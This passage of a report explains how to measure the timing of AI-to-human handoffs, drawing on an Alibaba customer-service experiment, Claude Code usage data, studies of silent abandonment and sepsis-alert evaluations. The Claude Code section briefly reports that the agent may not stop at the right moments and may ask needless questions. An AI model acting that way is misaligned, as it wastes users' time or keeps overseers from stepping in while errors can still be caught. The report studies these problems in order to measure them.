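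The forced answers give a second standard, the earliest turn from which the system's own answer stays correct. Like an internal risk score, it splits the delay into turns lost by failing to use the evidence and turns lost by hesitating, but it also works for systems without such a score. Only someone with the full transcript can know that an answer will stay correct, so this standard marks the limit of what the system could have done and is not a fair target for a live decision. The heat stroke case also shows that a correct answer can still be a guess.

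Because the script is fixed, the system can't ask its own questions. An evaluator who also wants to know whether it could have obtained the evidence sooner has to add simulated users who answer its questions.

Reports should give accuracy and delay together, because a system can improve either by sacrificing the other. It also helps to compare the system with a version of itself that always decides at the same turn, using the same conversations for both. If the system does no better when it chooses the moment than it does at the best fixed turn, it has shown no skill at timing. The published triage figures don't allow this comparison, because decisions at fixed turns were scored on 425 conversations, and decisions at a moment the model chose were scored on only 50 of them. Gemma-4-31B's agreement was 0.295 when it chose when to commit and 0.473 when it had to decide after four utterances,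 but the 50 conversations may have been harder.

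## Measuring handoff timing in live services

A replay test uses finished conversations, so an evaluator can label when a handoff was due and try several systems on the same conversations. In a live service, users wait in a real queue, some leave without saying so, and each handoff changes the rest of the conversation. Live data can still show how long people waited and what happened to them afterwards, if the operator logged the right events.

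### What the logs must record

Suppose conversation C2 opened at 10:00 and each turn took two minutes. A log detailed enough to measure handoff timing would contain all the events below except the due moment, which a reviewer adds later.

| Event in C2 | Time | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| A handoff is due (turn 4) | 10:08 | |
| System B's risk score first reaches the alert level (turn 9) | 10:18 | 10 |
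| System B decides to hand off and offers a transfer (turn 9) | 10:18 | 0 |
| The user accepts (turn 11) | 10:22 | 4 |
| A human sends a first reply | 10:47 | 25 |
| The user answers the human | 10:48 | 1 |
| The user confirms that the problem is solved and closes the chat | 10:59 | 11 |

The user waited 39 minutes for a human after needing one. The system accounted for 14 of those minutes, ten before System B detected the problem and four between its offer and the user's acceptance. The queue accounted for the other 25. If the operator hired enough staff to answer within five minutes, the total wait would fall to 19 minutes, whereas a perfect detector with the same queue would cut it only to 29. A dashboard that times only the queue would show the wait falling from 25 minutes to five with the new staff, and would omit the 14 minutes that remained.

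The log should keep every risk score, including those below the alert threshold, so that an evaluator can work out when a different threshold would have triggered a handoff. For each handoff, it should record the reason and whether the software, the user or a staff member started it. It should also record the queue length and software version at that moment, which help explain changes from week to week.

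Queue times should be reported with the share of users who gave up. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a result for a heavily loaded call centre in which hang-ups by 3.1 per cent of callers cut the average wait from 8.8 to 3.7 seconds. Callers who leave shorten the queue for everyone behind them, so the log has to record each departure as a competing event.

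### The Alibaba field experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where an AI agent handled standard customer problems under a human worker's supervision. From August 15 to 31, 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent on the chats it could take and handled the rest themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, 5.8 per cent of which the agent could take. The researchers compared the two groups' results with those from the first half of August, before the agent was in use.

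Across all chats, the agent shortened the average chat by about 3 per cent and did not clearly change customers' ratings or the share who came back about the same problem within seven days. In the chats it could take, duration fell by about 15 per cent, but ratings also fell, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of these customers who came back rose by 2.3 percentage points in the main analysis, which could be chance, and by a statistically significant 2.5 points in an analysis by the hour. In the chats that workers still handled alone, ratings rose by 0.09 points, possibly because workers who had the agent's help switched away from these chats less often.

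Humans finished about two-thirds of the chats that the agent took. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker if the request was beyond the agent's abilities or if the software detected frustration or doubt in the customer's messages. Workers could also step in before either alert. For comparison, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats one-to-one with chats that a worker in the other group had handled from the start. They matched the chats on twelve features, including the type of problem, the worker's record, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message.

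| What happened in the agent's chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days (percentage points) | Rating (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff because the request was beyond the AI's ability | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Handoff after detected frustration | 954 | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Handoff started by the worker | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
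| No handoff | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 (could be chance) | −0.86 |

Each figure is the difference from the matched chats. The paper reports its logarithmic estimates of duration directly as percentages, which would make the chats without a handoff 65 per cent shorter. The table instead shows those estimates converted to actual percentage differences.

Handoffs after detected frustration went worst and came latest. Workers contributed an average of 5.1 rounds to these chats, or 43 per cent of the total, which implies that the customer had already exchanged about seven rounds with the agent. For the other two kinds of handoff, the same calculation gives three or four rounds. Workers also seem to have tried less hard with frustrated customers. They sent 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other cases, and a language model rated them as proactive in 44 per cent of the chats,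 compared with 57 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers hold back when they think a chat cannot be rescued. They also cite the workers' smaller share of the rounds as a sign of low effort, but that share falls automatically when the agent's part of the chat is longer.

### Why the experiment does not prove that late handoffs repair less

The results fit the view that a human can repair more by arriving early. But Alibaba randomised only which workers had the agent, while the monitoring software and the workers determined when each handoff happened. A chat entered the frustration group only because the customer became upset, and such customers might have given low ratings and come back more often no matter when a human arrived. The matching cannot remove this difference, because a customer with the same opening message in the other group may have stayed calm throughout.

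Workers also chose which chats to take over early, and may have picked the ones they could still rescue. They stepped in for both technical and emotional reasons, and Alibaba's records don't show which applied in each chat. Analysts therefore can't compare early and late handoffs among upset customers alone, which would be a fairer test of timing.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the repeat contacts. Customers rated only about one chat in six. If the two estimates are independent, the 0.40-point gap in ratings between handoffs that workers started and those after detected frustration could easily be chance, while the 9-percentage-point gap in repeat contacts is unlikely to be. Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when there was no handoff, nearly as much as after a late one, so some of the drop may reflect customers' dislike of the agent, which was an early system by current standards.

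### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has timing data on a far larger scale, from people using its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile, so this trend describes rare and ambitious uses.

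Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. They also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

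In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Most of these stops are not handoffs, because the agent keeps the task. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

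These figures show that the agent sometimes stops on its own, and does so more often when the work is harder, but not whether it stops in time. Anthropic warns that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions. A 45-minute turn could be sound independent work, or the agent could have spent 40 of those minutes building on a mistake that a question in minute five would have prevented. An agent that asks many questions could be asking early about minor matters and missing the important ones.

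Measuring whether a handoff was on time still requires knowing when it was due, and some stops provide a natural reference point. When a user interrupts to correct the agent, a reviewer could mark the first action that the correction would have changed and measure the delay from there. When an agent is about to do something irreversible, such as emailing a customer, a request for approval is on time only if it comes before the action. Both methods require a record of the complete session. Anthropic can link the steps of a Claude Code session, but it has no reliable way to do so for agents that other companies build on its models, so it can count those agents' actions but can't time their stops.

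### Users who leave without saying so

Live logs often record a customer's departure as a success. SparrowDesk, a customer-support product, counts a problem as resolved by its AI, and bills the company using it, if the customer leaves after the AI's last answer and exchanges no messages for 24 hours. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on a forum for users of the support company Intercom, describes a similar rule for Intercom's AI agent, Fin. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer reopens the same conversation, but the post points out that this misses anyone who emails or phones instead. Under such rules, a vendor can count a missed handoff as a resolution and charge for it.

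People also leave silently while they wait for a human. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examined customers who sent a message while in the queue but wrote nothing more after a human joined. Some had read the answer and were satisfied, while others had left before it came. Across 17 companies, these unclear cases made up 3 to 70 per cent of conversations, with an average of 22 per cent. As far as the researchers know, every company counts them all as served.

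At one US telecommunications company, the researchers used a text classifier to separate the two groups. It labelled 12.6 per cent of all conversations as silent departures, which made up 71.3 per cent of all departures from the queue. These figures imply that about 18 per cent of customers left the queue, but only 5 per cent did so visibly. The human's first reply therefore does not prove that help arrived, and in the log for C2 the proof is the user's answer at 10:48.

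Satisfied customers and customers who give up both stop writing, so a timeout can't be used to distinguish them. In *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov tried to detect when a chat had really ended, using 70,662 conversations between a food delivery company's customers and its staff. They labelled 5,145 chats as successful because the customer gave a clear sign, such as thanks. They confirmed that 96 had closed too early because the customer returned within an hour and complained of being cut off. The other 93 per cent of chats fitted neither group.

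The researchers estimated from these labels that the company's software closed about 19 per cent of all chats too early. The software closed 27 per cent of chats, so about seven in ten of its closures would have been premature. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on 96 customers who complained, and they may differ from those who didn't. The test of detection methods was also small, with 19 chats of each kind in each round. In that test, a small language model trained on the text recognised premature endings well, giving the right answer a probability close to 90 per cent. Models that used only the timing of messages did much worse, because the probability they gave to a chat being over rose as the silence lasted.

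### The Epic sepsis alert

A handoff also changes the rest of the conversation, which may then include the human's questions about the danger and the user's fuller account of it. A detector that uses those messages will look accurate, but its warning will come too late to be useful.

Hospitals had this problem with a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. The original version rated each patient's risk every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, then repeated the test without the predictions that came too late to help. In the table, an area under the ROC curve of 0.5 is no better than chance.

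| Predictions included | Area under the ROC curve | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's risk score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues scored each stay by its highest risk estimate, which tends to be higher in longer records, so part of the drop may come from cutting the records short. Epic replied that organisations using the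 model in other workflows had reported benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that does much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model missed 40 per cent of septic patients. In those it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the staff, but it also produced many false alarms.

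The alerts were live during that study, so some of them may have prompted the orders that the researchers counted as staff recognising sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the new model on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the results. On one standard definition of sepsis, the area under the curve was 0.89. It did not fall when the researchers kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate test. The result can therefore change considerably depending on which action researchers count as a human noticing.

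Evaluators should discard every prediction made after a staff member stepped in or the user asked for a human. They can also run a new detector alongside the live system without letting it act, and record when it would have handed off. This record ends when the live system hands off, so if the new detector has not triggered a handoff by then, its handoff time is censored.

### Auditing conversations without a handoff

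Staff can judge whether each case handed to them needed a human. Nobody routinely reads the cases the AI keeps, so a service can measure precision from ordinary work but can't count missed handoffs or calculate recall.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations that never led to a handoff gives an estimate of how many handoffs the system missed. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations, hands off 500 and finds that 400 of those needed a human. Reviewers then read 500 of the other 9,500 and find ten that needed one, or 2 per cent. This suggests about 190 missed handoffs, so the system handed off 400 of the roughly 590 conversations that needed a human, a recall of 68 per cent. Because the sample contains only ten missed handoffs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 54 to 81 per cent.

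Reviewers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of conversations by sampling some groups more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. Good groups to oversample are conversations with a risk score just below the threshold, those in which the user stopped replying, and those after which the user contacted the service again. Some of the sample must still come from low-scoring conversations, because a detector gives low scores to dangers it cannot recognise.

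Reviewers should mark the due moment in each missed case by the same rules they use for cases with a handoff. The operator can then include the missed cases in its delay curves, using the sampling weights.

### Randomising the threshold

An audit measures delay but not how much harm the delay did. To measure the harm, the operator can randomize the timing of handoffs. Suppose Alibaba's software rated frustration from 1 to 5 and alerted the worker at 4. Whenever a chat first reached 3, the software could randomly either hand it off at once or continue until the rating reached 4. The two groups of chats would be alike on average when they first reached 3, including in ways the logs don't record.

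The analysis must compare everyone in the two groups, including customers in the second group who never reached 4. Comparing only the customers who got a handoff would repeat the problem in the original experiment. In Alibaba's data, 43 per cent of customers came back about the same problem. At that rate of return, a test would need about 4,300 chats in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of three percentage points. The 302 workers received 972 frustration alerts in 17 days. If alerts kept coming at that pace, the test would take about five months.

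Handing off more chats early can also lengthen the queue for customers in the other group, which would make early handoffs look better than they are. Operators with a shared queue can randomise whole shifts or sites instead, though they will need more data.

In urgent cases, where random delays would be unethical, an operator can still compare its current threshold with a more cautious one, so that nobody waits longer for a handoff than under the existing rule. Before the test starts, the operator should set aside enough staff for the extra cases and agree on which results would end the test.

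### Following up what happened to the user

Trials and audits both depend on a good outcome measure. Repeat contact is easy to collect and does not depend on who chooses to fill in a survey. Another request on Intercom's forum, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), was for this measure for customers who had stopped replying, and Intercom has marked it as released. The count should cover every channel, which requires an identifier that links each customer's contacts. The food delivery data had no such identifier, so the researchers had to match returning customers by hand, which is one reason they confirmed only 96 early closures.

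But a customer who has given up on the company never comes back, and looks the same in this measure as one whose problem is solved. The operator can find out how common this is by contacting a small random sample of the people who went silent and asking whether they got help, and when. For users in crisis, the operator should ask during the conversation for permission to check on them later.
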